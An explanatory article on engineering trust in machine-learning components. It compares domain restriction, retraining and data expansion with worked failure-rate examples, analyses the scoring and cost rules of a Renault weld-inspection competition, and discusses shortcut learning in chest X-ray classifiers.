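# Restricting the operating domain, retraining or adding data: how engineers choose among ways to make an AI component trustworthy

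## AI components, their operating domains and the ways to raise trust in them

An AI component is a part of a larger system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such components inspect welds in car factories, flag disease on chest X-rays, look for runways from the cockpit and steer robotaxis. Many work well under most conditions but badly under a few, and engineers may have to search deliberately to find those few. Once they know of a weak condition, they can bar the component from operating under it, change the model, or collect more data. Barring the component reduces the service it can provide, a changed model may fail where the old one worked, and good data are slow and expensive to gather.

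A small driverless shuttle in a European town, for example, might have a camera behind the windscreen that takes ten pictures a second, a neural network that picks out the traffic signs in them, and conventional software that slows or stops the vehicle. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it on photographs in which people have marked the signs, adjusting those values until the outputs match the marks well enough. They keep other photographs back for tuning and testing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning applications (2024) distinguishes the training set, which establishes the model's behaviour, from a validation set for tuning its settings and a test set for measuring its performance independently.

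Engineers have some choice in where an AI component ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats the model and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs as one component, as does EASA. This choice has a large effect on the component's error rate. A network that is wrong on 1% of pictures, at ten pictures a second, is wrong 360 times an hour, but few of those errors reach the brakes if the component reports a sign only after several detections. Pai's example, an aid that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign, requires a set number of detections within a run of 12 images.

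EASA's guidance excludes networks that keep learning in service. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, so if it gets a picture wrong once, it will get it wrong every time. It also doesn't wear out. As Pai explains, its failure rate depends on how often it receives the kinds of pictures it gets wrong, which depends on where and when people use it.

### The operating domain and the training data

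The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system or component. The term comes from automated driving. For the shuttle, the ODD might be six named streets in daylight, in any weather except snow, at up to 30 km/h when dry and 15 km/h in rain. Specialists usually write such a list by hand early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it from recorded data instead, partly because conditions interact in ways that are hard to write down.

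EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the AI component, which may be narrower, for instance with stricter weather limits. The shuttle could then drive through heavy rain with an attendant at the controls, even though heavy rain is outside the sign detector's ODD.

An ODD of this kind consists of words and ranges, while the network receives only pixels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) conceptually distinguishes a domain that people describe by weather, road features and traffic from the distribution of the sensor data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the model's training data. Whether an input is OOD is therefore a separate question from whether it lies outside the ODD.

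Suppose one of the six streets has a rare warning sign that appears in only a few of the training photographs. The street, hour and weather are all within the permitted limits, but the network has had almost no examples of the sign to learn from. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give a rare traffic sign as their example of a gap inside the ODD. A worn camera mount that shakes and blurs the pictures causes much the same problem, even on a clear day in a permitted street.

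Conversely, training data can cover conditions outside the ODD. If the developers used public photographs that include night scenes, a midnight picture resembles many of the training images but is still outside a daylight-only ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared 12,212 training images for a runway detector with the range of aircraft positions and angles in its ODD. Only 7,868, about 64%, fell inside that range, and the team removed the rest before training.

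Answering these two questions does not establish whether the network gets a given picture right. Networks often cope with pictures unlike their training data, and they make errors on ordinary ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2022) defines the perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor as a function that returns 0 for every input from the training distribution and 1 for every other input. Because this definition does not refer to the network's answers, a monitor could satisfy it and still let through every error on pictures from the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues trace some of these errors to training, because developers who tune a network for the highest overall score can end up with one that never learned a particular sign.

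The ODD may be incomplete. EASA calls an input a novelty if it satisfies every listed limit but would have fallen outside the ODD if the engineers had described the domain with at least one more parameter. Low sun on wet asphalt could be a novelty for the shuttle, since the list covers rain and daylight but not the angle of the sun. Kaakai and colleagues warn in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) that monitoring in operation may not detect novelties. A monitor that checks only the listed limits would miss a novelty because it breaks none of them.

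Data drift is a change over time in the whole stream of inputs a component receives, compared with its training data. For example, the town might replace its signs with a more reflective type, or the camera lens might slowly cloud over. In one form of drift, covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues mention a model that developers trained on daytime images and then used at night, and rain heavier than the designers had planned for. Drift can also happen without any single picture being unusual. If the training photographs contain some rain and the winter brings twice as much, each picture may look normal while the failure rate rises.

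### Finding weaknesses, catching them in use, removing them

A trust-improvement method is any activity that makes reliance on an AI component better justified. These methods serve different purposes, and a team that confuses them may not get the improvement it needs. For example, a team can spend months developing explanations that help people understand a component without making it more reliable.

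Engineers evaluate robustness to find weaknesses before a component is used. A robust component keeps performing when disturbances such as blur or a change of light affect its inputs. The shuttle's developers could darken their test photographs, or add artificial rain in steps, and count the missed signs at each step. Stricter methods seek to guarantee that the output for a single picture will not change. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a review from the train maker Alstom, write this guarantee as f(x) = f(x + δ) for every disturbance δ smaller than some bound c. The guarantee covers only stability. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every input is perfectly robust but useless.

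Explainability is the degree to which engineers can show people which factors drove a model's output. A heat map over a photograph might show that the shuttle's network detects stop signs largely by the junction behind them, which would be a good reason to test it on stop signs in other settings. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are cautious about explanations computed after training because these may misrepresent the model's reasoning, for example when the popular method SHAP divides credit among input factors that vary together. For safety-related work, they recommend models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. This is hard to do for camera images because, as Dario and colleagues note, computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks.

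A runtime monitor checks whether the system can still rely on the AI component during use. Designers can base the monitor on the component's inputs, internal state or outputs. If the system can no longer rely on the component, it switches to a fallback, in which a person or a simpler function takes over or the vehicle comes to a safe stop.

Restriction, retraining and dataset expansion address the weakness itself. Restriction removes a condition from the ODD so that the component no longer operates under it. Retraining fits the model again to change its behaviour, and dataset expansion adds real or synthetic examples to the training or test data.

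| Method | What it tells or changes | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness evaluation | Shows how performance falls as a disturbance grows | Cover disturbances that nobody thought to try |
| Explainability | Shows which factors seem to have driven an output | Prove that the model really works that way |
| Runtime monitor | Signals during use that an output may be unreliable | Make the model better, or help without a fallback |
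| Restriction | Takes a condition out of the ODD | Improve the component in that condition, or enforce itself |
| Retraining | Changes the model's behaviour | Guarantee that every case that used to work still does |
| Dataset expansion | Adds examples for training, for testing or for both | Change the model until someone retrains it |

In practice, restricting an AI component's operating domain requires a rule, a monitor and a fallback, and the restriction is only as effective as the weakest of the three. For example, a rule that the shuttle's detector must not be used in heavy rain has no effect unless something on board can detect heavy rain and something else can take over from the detector.

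Retraining and dataset expansion are separate measures, though they often go together and people tend to speak of them as one thing. The shuttle's developers could photograph 5,000 signs in the rain and put all the photographs in the test set. This would not change the network, but it would give the developers a far better idea of how it performs in rain, which may be what they need to decide on a restriction. They could also retrain without new photographs, by giving more weight to the rainy pictures they already have or by changing the settings of the training procedure.

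The right remedy depends on the cause of the weakness. If a rare sign has too few photographs, the obvious remedy is to add data. If the network failed to learn a sign despite having enough photographs, a different training run may be enough. Hodge and colleagues give another example, a Chinese road sign, which lies outside the ODD of a vehicle for the European market. Unless the maker wants to sell in China, the sensible response is to detect the sign and not rely on the network's output for it.

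Retraining also causes regressions, cases that the earlier version handled correctly and the updated one gets wrong, so developers must repeat much of the testing. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that retraining after drift means managing a change to the ODD as well, a process they describe as costly and long.

### The arithmetic of conditions

Restriction and retraining can be compared with a short sum. Zhao and colleagues divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, multiply the share of use that falls in each cell by the probability of failure there, and add up the products. The same sum works for broad conditions such as weather and for failures per hour:

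R = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₙλₙ

Here R is the overall failure rate, p is the share of operating time in each condition, and λ is the failure rate in that condition.

Suppose that the shuttle drives in dry weather for 95% of its hours and in heavy rain for the other 5%. Its sign detector misses a sign altogether once per million hours in dry weather and 100 times per million hours in heavy rain. These figures are invented. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 failures per million hours, and rain accounts for 84% of it. If winter doubles the share of rain to 10%, this data drift raises the rate to 10.9, even though the network has not changed.

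Perfect restriction to dry weather lowers the failure rate to 1.0 per million hours and takes the detector out of service for 5% of scheduled hours. That 1.0 is residual risk, the risk that remains after all the measures. A real monitor misses some rain. If it misses a tenth of the rainy hours, the detector operates in 95% + 0.5% = 95.5% of scheduled hours, with 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 failures per million scheduled hours. The rate per million operating hours is therefore 1.45 / 0.955, or about 1.52. About a third of those failures happen in the missed rainy hours, which make up about half a per cent of the operating time.

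If the developers retrain the network instead, it fails ten times per million hours in rain, a tenfold improvement, but 1.2 times per million hours in dry weather, which is 20% worse. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.64 failures per million hours, and the shuttle keeps its full service.

| Option | Failures per million hours operated | Service kept |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.95 | 100% |
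| Perfect restriction to dry weather | 1.00 | 95% |
| Restriction, monitor misses a tenth of rainy hours | 1.52 | 95.5% |
| Retraining | 1.64 | 100% |

The two realistic options have similar failure rates, and small changes reverse their order. Retraining gives the lower rate once the monitor misses more than about 12% of the rainy hours. The benefits of retraining and restriction do not simply add up. The retrained network, restricted perfectly to dry weather, fails 1.2 times per million hours, which is more often than the old network under the same restriction.

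If the monitor also rejects a tenth of the dry hours by mistake, service falls to 86%. The failure rate rises slightly, to 1.58, because the rainy hours the monitor misses make up a larger share of the hours that remain. Real monitors can raise many more false alarms. In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, three monitors in series caught about half of the images on which the detector erred, but they also rejected images on which it was right, and these made up 31% of all images.

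### Severity, the fallback and uncertain rates

The sum counts a missed parking sign and a missed stop sign equally, though only the missed stop sign is likely to hurt somebody. Safety engineers tie the tolerable failure rate to the harm. Pai explains that in aviation, a failure with a minor effect, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur up to once per thousand flight hours, and failures with worse effects have lower limits. European railways use four safety integrity levels. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the lowest level allows between one and ten hazards per million hours for each function, and the highest allows fewer than one per hundred million hours. If every missed sign were a hazard, all the options in the example would meet the lowest level and none would meet the next one up.

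The example also assumes that the hours removed by restriction carry no risk, which is false if passengers still travel during them. Suppose a remote driver takes over in heavy rain and misses 20 signs per million hours. Over all scheduled hours, perfect restriction then gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 missed signs per million hours, so retraining, at 1.64, is safer. The two options are equally safe when the remote driver misses about 14 signs per million hours. In its *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), EASA makes the related point that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training, alerts and the means to override. An emergency stop also carries risk, since a shuttle standing in a wet road obstructs the traffic behind it.

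Nobody knows the failure rates exactly. If the true rate in rain is between 50 and 200 per million hours, the unmodified detector's total failure rate is between 3.45 and 10.95. The shares of time are also uncertain, and each additional percentage point of rain adds about one failure per million hours. Zhao and colleagues carry both uncertainties through the sum to obtain an upper bound with a stated level of confidence. Their method assumes that the available data represent real use, but they warn that this may not hold because developers tend to collect balanced data. In a test set with equal amounts of dry weather and rain, the unmodified detector would appear to fail 50.5 times per million hours instead of 5.95.

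Broad conditions can also hide differences in performance. "Heavy rain" may average a steady downpour that the network handles well and a cloudburst in which it is nearly useless. Finer cells would separate the two, but many would contain no data. Zhao and colleagues met this problem even in a toy example with 250 × 250 cells and only two input dimensions, whereas a photograph has a dimension for every pixel. They had to fill in the correct answer for empty cells by a vote among the model's own predictions.

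Low failure rates also take a long time to confirm. To support the claim of ten failures per million hours in rain with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 300,000 rainy hours without a failure, or six million hours of ordinary service. The share of rain that a monitor misses is much easier to measure, since a few hundred rainy hours would give a fair estimate. A restriction also makes the total less sensitive to the failure rate in rain, which is the hardest number to know. With the monitor that misses a tenth of the rain, varying that rate over the same range of 50 to 200 changes the total only from about 1.3 to 2.0.

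## Weld inspection at Renault: when to pass an image to a human

Renault has human operators check the welds on its car bodies, for legal reasons connected with user safety. The company wants an AI component to clear the good welds first, using photographs from the production line, so that operators have fewer to inspect. It worked on this within Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), an announcement from IRT SystemX, one of the programme's research institutes, reports that quality managers were reluctant to use the system on critical welds even after engineers had established that it was feasible.

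In 2025 the programme's partners turned the task into a public competition. The competition's web page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, describes 22,851 photographs of three welding seams. Of these photographs, 500 (2.2%) show a defect. An entrant's component must label each photograph "good", "defective" or "unknown".

According to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, the operator reviews every photograph that the component does not classify as good, including those of rejected welds. When the component rejects a weld, it should give the position of the suspected defect, which shortens the check. Welds classified as good skip this review, so the Foundation requires that the component never classify a defective weld as good.

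### Two versions of the operating domain

The component must also answer "unknown" for any photograph outside its ODD. The organisers published two sets of limits that do not match. The Foundation's specification allows little variation in rotation but a lot in position. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, which sets out how the organisers test and score entries, does the reverse.

| Condition | Specification | Range used in the tests |
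|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 10° either way | 30° either way |
| Shift | 5 mm, about 100 pixels | 20 pixels along each axis |
| Brightness | 60 to 140 lumens | Until the weld is no longer visible |
| Blur | Variable | Until the weld is no longer visible |

A component that follows the specification would answer "unknown" for a weld rotated by 20°, and would probably score lower in a test that requires a verdict. A weld shifted by 60 pixels is within the specification, but the tests don't include shifts that large.

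The organisers confirm in the competition's *FAQ* that the limit for blur and brightness is the point at which a human eye can no longer see the weld. This is easy to explain to an operator but hard to apply to borderline images. When an entrant asked about two photographs, the organisers put one inside the domain because the weld was visible despite an obstacle, and called the other, a dark one, ambiguous. If an image is passed to an operator because nobody can see the weld in it, the operator presumably has to go and look at the car.

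### When a human check is the cheapest answer

The component's answer can still be uncertain inside the ODD. The organisers set a cost for each combination of answer and true state, so engineers can calculate when an uncertain answer should go to a human for checking.

| | Answer "good" | Answer "unknown" | Answer "defective" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld is good | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Weld is defective | 3,000 | 41 | 26.4 |

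Let p be the probability that the weld in a photograph is defective. The expected cost of each answer is the cost for a good weld times (1 − p), plus the cost for a defective weld times p:

Good: 0.4(1 − p) + 3,000p = 0.4 + 2,999.6p

Unknown: 20(1 − p) + 41p = 20 + 21p

Defective: 30(1 − p) + 26.4p = 30 − 3.6p

"Good" and "unknown" cost the same when 0.4 + 2,999.6p = 20 + 21p, which gives p = 19.6 / 2,978.6, or about 0.66%. "Unknown" and "defective" cost the same when 20 + 21p = 30 − 3.6p, which gives p = 10 / 24.6, or about 41%. The cheapest policy is to pass the weld if p is below 0.66%, reject it if p is above 41%, and answer "unknown" in between.

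The lower limit is strict because the component can approve a weld only with evidence that cuts the chance of a defect to less than a third of the average, which is 2.2% for photographs in the competition. A component that had learned only this average would send every photograph to the operator, at a cost of about 20.5 each.

Even so, the policy conflicts with the Foundation's rule that a defective weld must never pass. Suppose 1,000 photographs each have a 0.5% chance of showing a defect. Passing them costs 15.4 per photograph on average and checking them costs 20.1, so the policy passes them all, and about five defective welds go through. Raising the cost of a miss reduces the lower limit, but any finite cost still lets some defective welds pass. The Foundation notes that some seams are more critical than others. If a miss on such a seam cost 6,000, the lower limit would fall to 0.33%.

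The calculation also assumes that the operator is always right, but the Foundation lists human error among the reasons for the project. Suppose that operators miss 5% of the defective welds they review, whichever label the component gave, and that each miss costs 3,000. The two limits hardly change, to 0.69% and 42%, but the residual risk rises considerably because 5% of the defective welds that the component correctly sent for review would still leave the factory.

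### Calibration near the lower limit

These limits are only useful if the component's probabilities are well calibrated. Of the photographs it gives a 0.5% chance of showing a defect, about 0.5% should show one. Errors near the lower limit raise the expected cost by far the most. If the component reports 0.5% when the true figure is 2%, it passes the weld at an expected cost of 60.4, when a check would have cost 20.4. If it reports 50% when the true figure is 30%, it rejects a weld that it should have called unknown, and this mistake costs only 2.6.

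Engineers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is not specific to the lower limit, and good welds dominate it because nearly all the photographs show them.

Chen and Zeng show in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, that a low calibration error can be misleading. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the competition's photographs in two ways. Ordinary training produced a network that found 50% of the defective welds in the test set. Giving the rare defective welds more weight in training raised this to 91%, but also raised the calibration error from 0.0096 to 0.0234.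 Even the lower error, an average gap of about one percentage point, is larger than the 0.66% limit on which the decision depends.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a network's confidence. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that the confidence fits a set of labelled examples as well as possible. Across eight scenarios, it raised the cost of a decision rule based on the resulting probabilities by an average of 0.625 per photograph. Chen and Zeng think this is probably because good welds outnumber defective ones by 45 to 1 and so determine the number.

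The competition's organisers measure calibration separately for good and defective welds, which is better. Their text gives defective welds 80% of the weight, but the formula below it reverses the two weights.

A well-calibrated component can also become miscalibrated after deployment. If a worn welding robot tripled the odds of a defect while the photographs of good and bad welds looked the same as before, a weld reported to have a 0.5% chance of a defect would have a chance of about 1.5%. The component would keep passing welds that it should send for a check.

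### Deciding with imperfect probabilities

Chen and Zeng's own method, CCCP-Bayes, is meant to rely less on these probabilities. Its first stage uses conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from examples with known answers. The researchers give each example a strangeness score, 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. They then set the threshold so that a chosen share of the scores, 1 − α, are at or below it. For a new photograph, the method keeps each label whose score is within the threshold. If only one label remains, the method gives it as the answer, and if both or neither remain, it treats the photograph as ambiguous.

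A single threshold for all welds would again mostly reflect the good ones. Class-conditional conformal prediction (CCCP) therefore sets one threshold from good welds and another from defective ones. CCCP-Bayes adds a second stage for ambiguous photographs only, using the three formulas above to pick the answer with the lowest expected cost.

The table shows the average cost per test photograph. In the "tenfold" columns, Chen and Zeng multiplied the two costs of answering "unknown" by ten.

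| Decision rule | Ordinary training | Ordinary, tenfold | Weighted training | Weighted, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "unknown" answer | 33.9 | 33.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Lowest expected cost | 9.4 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Conformal, one threshold | 8.0 | 23.4 | 5.3 | 17.1 |
| Conformal, threshold per class | 8.0 | 15.6 | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| One threshold, then expected cost | 9.4 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
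| CCCP-Bayes | 9.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

For comparison, a perfect component would cost 0.97 per photograph on this test set, and sending every photograph to the operator would cost 20.5. The network with ordinary training, which had to choose between "good" and "defective", was therefore considerably worse than using no AI.

Two fixes worked about equally well. Retraining the network on the same photographs with more weight on the defective ones cut the cost from 33.9 to 7.5. Keeping the old network and adding a conformal rule that let it answer "unknown" cut the cost to 8.0. Doing both reduced it only to 5.3, probably because the two measures prevent many of the same mistakes.

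Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost would be the best possible rule if the probabilities were right. But on the network with weighted training, this rule did worse than having no "unknown" answer. It was apparently too cautious. At the tenfold cost, it never answered "unknown" and, judging by its costs, rejected about a quarter of the good welds.

At the official costs, CCCP-Bayes was not the cheapest rule for either network. At the tenfold price, it was the cheapest only for the weaker network. In that case, conformal prediction with one threshold labelled only 6.9% of the defective welds defective, compared with 86.9% with a separate threshold for each class. Chen and Zeng therefore present their method as protection against bad cases and do not claim that it is always best.

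The tenfold test is rather artificial. By the formulas above, once the penalty for "unknown" rises by about 48%, that answer no longer has the lowest expected penalty at any probability, so the second stage never chooses it when the penalty is ten times the original. The test also left the penalty for a rejection unchanged, although in Renault's process the operator reviews rejected welds too.

The differences between the better rules are also small for a test set with 100 defective welds among 4,552. One extra miss adds about 0.65 to the average cost, which is more than the gap of 0.58 at the official price between the two purely conformal rules on the network with weighted training. Chen and Zeng repeated each experiment 100 times, but they reshuffled only the examples that set the thresholds and kept the same networks and test photographs.

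More photographs of defective welds, specifically, would help here. Chen and Zeng set the threshold for defective welds from about 25 examples. With so few, conformal prediction can't guarantee that it will wrongly exclude the label "defective" for fewer than about 4% of defective welds, unless it keeps that label for every photograph. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.5% would take 199 examples. Either guarantee covers only the first stage and holds only while new photographs resemble the examples.

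None of the six rules met the Foundation's requirement. With the tenfold penalty, CCCP-Bayes on the better network labelled 95.8% of the defective welds as defective and never answered "unknown", so it passed about four of the 100 defective welds as good.

### What a better model is worth

Engineers can use the same costs to estimate what an improved model is worth, by counting the photographs it would no longer send to the operator as "unknown". Each good weld that moves from "unknown" to "good" saves 20 − 0.4 = 19.6. Each defective weld that moves from "unknown" to "defective" saves 41 − 26.4 = 14.6. A defective weld that moves from "unknown" to "good" costs an extra 2,959, which cancels the saving on 151 good welds.

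Suppose a factory takes 100,000 photographs a year and its component returns "unknown" for 10,000 of them (both figures are invented). A retrained model correctly classifies 4,000 of these, passing 3,900 good welds and rejecting 100 defective ones. The saving is 3,900 × 19.6 + 100 × 14.6 = 77,900 a year. The matrix has no stated unit, but the Foundation describes the operational cost measure as a financial gain in euros.

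If the new model passes three of those 100 defective welds, the saving falls to about 69,000. The factory must also subtract about 2,974 for each defective weld that the old model rejected and the new one passes. These regressions do not appear in a count of "unknown" answers, so the team has to compare the two models on every photograph. The new model would still save money if it passed 26 of the 100 defective welds, so the team has good reason not to decide by cost alone.

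The calculation can also show what a restriction costs. Say that 3,000 of the 10,000 photographs are too blurred for the ODD because the production line vibrates. A model that handled them perfectly would save at most 3,000 × 19.6 = 58,800 a year, so the factory should pay no more than that each year for extra data and retraining to cover blur. A stiffer camera mount might solve the problem for less.

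### Testing with blur, light, rotation and shift

The organisers evaluate robustness by rotating, shifting, blurring, darkening and brightening test photographs by increasing amounts. They plot performance against the strength of each disturbance, and the area under the curve is the robustness score for that disturbance. Blur and brightness each count for 30% of the combined score, and rotation and shift each count for 20%.

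The area is convenient for ranking components, but it doesn't show where in the blur range a component fails, which is what a designer most needs to know. One component might perform perfectly over the first three quarters of the range and fail completely after that, while another scores 75% at every blur level. Both have an area of 0.75. The designer could make the first safe by setting the blur limit at the point where it fails, but would need to retrain the second because it does no better on sharper images.

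The score for rotation also depends on the range of angles tested. The test continues to 30°, so a component that works perfectly up to the specified 10° and fails beyond it would get about a third of the marks.

Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a Confiance.ai procedure that is better suited to setting limits. The engineers first decide how far performance may fall under a disturbance of a given strength. If the fall is within the tolerance, the component meets the requirement. If it is slightly too large, they weaken the disturbance until the component passes, which tells them how much it can withstand. If it is far too large, they stop. Awadid and Robert concentrate on such tests partly because formal proofs of robustness are not feasible for some models. The programme tried the procedure on weld inspection, but the results are confidential. CEA-List, a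 French research institute, used its test software AIMOS to compare several models on poor photographs of Renault's rear-axle welds.

The result also depends on the performance measure. The organisers first used precision, the share of positive answers that are correct. If "defective" is the positive answer, a component that flags one obvious defect and passes all the others has perfect precision. In June 2025 they switched to the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases that the component finds. F1 penalises missed defects, but it weights a miss and a false alarm equally, while the cost matrix weights a miss a hundred times as heavily.

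### Recognising photographs outside the domain

The organisers test separately whether a component can recognise photographs that do not allow a reliable verdict. They call these out-of-distribution, but their criterion is whether the weld is sufficiently visible, so the test checks whether a photograph falls within the ODD. One test set contains real photographs that are very blurred, badly lit or obstructed. The other contains photographs that the organisers spoiled artificially, for example with strong colour errors or dead pixels. The real set counts for 70% of the result.

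*How to build your AI component*, the instructions for entrants, leaves the design of the detector open. The component returns a number for each photograph, and 1 or more means the photograph is outside the domain. The organisers calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph from outside the domain gets a higher number than a randomly chosen one from inside it. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5.

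The AUROC ignores the threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every normal photograph 0.2 and every bad one 0.4 would get a perfect AUROC. In the factory, its scores would never reach the threshold of 1, so it would never send a photograph to the operator. The organisers acknowledge in the *FAQ* that their evaluation does not really use the threshold.

They also chose test photographs that are unambiguous to a human, either clearly visible or severely degraded. This avoids arguments about the right answer, but it leaves out dim or partly blurred photographs like the one the organisers struggled to classify. A high AUROC on easy cases is therefore weak evidence that a component will pass the right borderline photographs to a human.

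### One score for six attributes

The organisers combine everything into a single trust score. They rescale each of six results so that they are comparable, and then take a weighted average:

score = 0.3 × performance + 0.15 × uncertainty + 0.25 × robustness + 0.2 × OOD monitoring + 0.05 × generalisation + 0.05 × drift

Uncertainty covers whether the component's probabilities are calibrated and whether using them lowers the cost. Generalisation is performance on types of weld that the organisers left out of the training data. For drift, the organisers apply gradually stronger disturbances to a sequence of photographs, and measure the cost of the component's errors and how well it detects the bad photographs at the end.

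To show what the score adds to ordinary accuracy, the organisers invented two virtual solutions with the same performance and generalisation. One also has mechanisms for uncertainty, robustness, OOD monitoring and drift, and it scores much better on those four attributes, which make up 65% of the total. Suppose both solutions score 90 on the attributes they share, and the one with trust mechanisms scores 80 on the rest while the other scores 40. The totals would be 83.5 and 57.5, although both solutions would get the same result on a conventional accuracy test. The organisers wrote the virtual solutions' outputs by hand, so the comparison shows that the score responds to such mechanisms if they work, but not how well any real mechanism works on welds.

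On 13 June 2025 the organisers revised the scoring after feedback from the warm-up round. Besides adopting F1, they adjusted several formulas and weights so that a perfect solution gets full marks on every attribute. They also extended the drift test, in which defective welds had been too common, and stretched the scale so that a poor solution scores around 10 and a good one, with an error rate of about 3%, scores around 90.

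A component that always answers "unknown" now has a trust score of about 10. It would never pass a defective weld, and on Chen and Zeng's test set it would cost less than their ordinary network without an "unknown" answer. But it would leave the operators with the same work they have today. The trust score therefore measures usefulness as well as safety, so a component with a low score is not necessarily dangerous.

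The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that real entrants raised the aggregate score from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. If the 30 dates from before June, some of the rise may come from the new scale. By the published timetable, the revision came two months into the development phase, although the association's *Terms & Conditions* allowed changes to the formula only until that phase began. On the revised scale, 85 is slightly below the score of the organisers' "good" virtual solution, which has error rates of 2.5% to 5% in classification and 5% in OOD detection. Chen and Zeng report costs but no trust score, so their results can't be placed on this scale.

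### Can strength in one attribute hide failure in another?

A total of 85 could mean 85 on every attribute, or full marks on five attributes and zero on uncertainty. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can hide a complete failure on a critical attribute in this way. If a system gets zero on a critical attribute with weight w and full marks on everything else, its total is 1 − w. It therefore beats a system that gets the same mark b on every attribute, where b is slightly below 1 − w. With the weld weights, a component with no working OOD detection could score 80 and beat a component that scores 79 on everything.

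Such an extreme case is less likely for some attributes than for others. The organisers use F1 for both performance and robustness, so a poor classifier will do badly on both. OOD detection is easier to neglect because it depends on a separate output. The organisers rank entrants by total score, and drift has a weight of only 0.05, so a team that ignores it loses at most five points.

Researchers in Confiance.ai knew about the problem before the competition. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) write that a major limitation of the weighted sum is that it treats the criteria as independent. They recommend the Choquet integral, which can account for interactions between criteria. *BACQ* (2024), a paper on benchmarks for quantum computers, explains one form of it, which gives part of the weight to the lower of two marks. If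 robustness is 1 and OOD monitoring is 0, an equal average is 0.5. Putting half of the weight on the lower mark gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. This reduces the masking, but good marks on other criteria can still make up for the loss.

A stricter method is to cap the total when a critical attribute fails. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, does this, and several of the systems it covers score exactly 30 as a result. Another option is to avoid a total for some purposes. *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) proposes a set of trust measures for industrial AI components, many of which are not meant to be combined.

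*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* uses the total only to rank systems that have already met every essential requirement. For the weld component, the first such requirement would be the Foundation's rule on defective welds. It would state how many defective welds to test and require that the component pass none of them as good. Meeting it would still be modest evidence, because a component that passed none of 100 defective welds could have a true miss rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

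## Chest X-ray classifiers: what explanations reveal and when more data hurts

Renault's component inspects three welding seams for one company, but developers of chest X-ray classifiers usually want one model to work in many hospitals, where scanners, patients and labelling methods differ. A model can learn those differences instead of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that the model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection with it.

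### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested each classifier on new images from both sources and from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC, here for pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without.

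| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on pooled data had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The gap arises because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. If you draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined test set, about three times in four the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right, and its AUROC is 0.861.

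The pooled classifier could follow much the same rule because the hospital can be identified from the image. The team trained a separate network to do this, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

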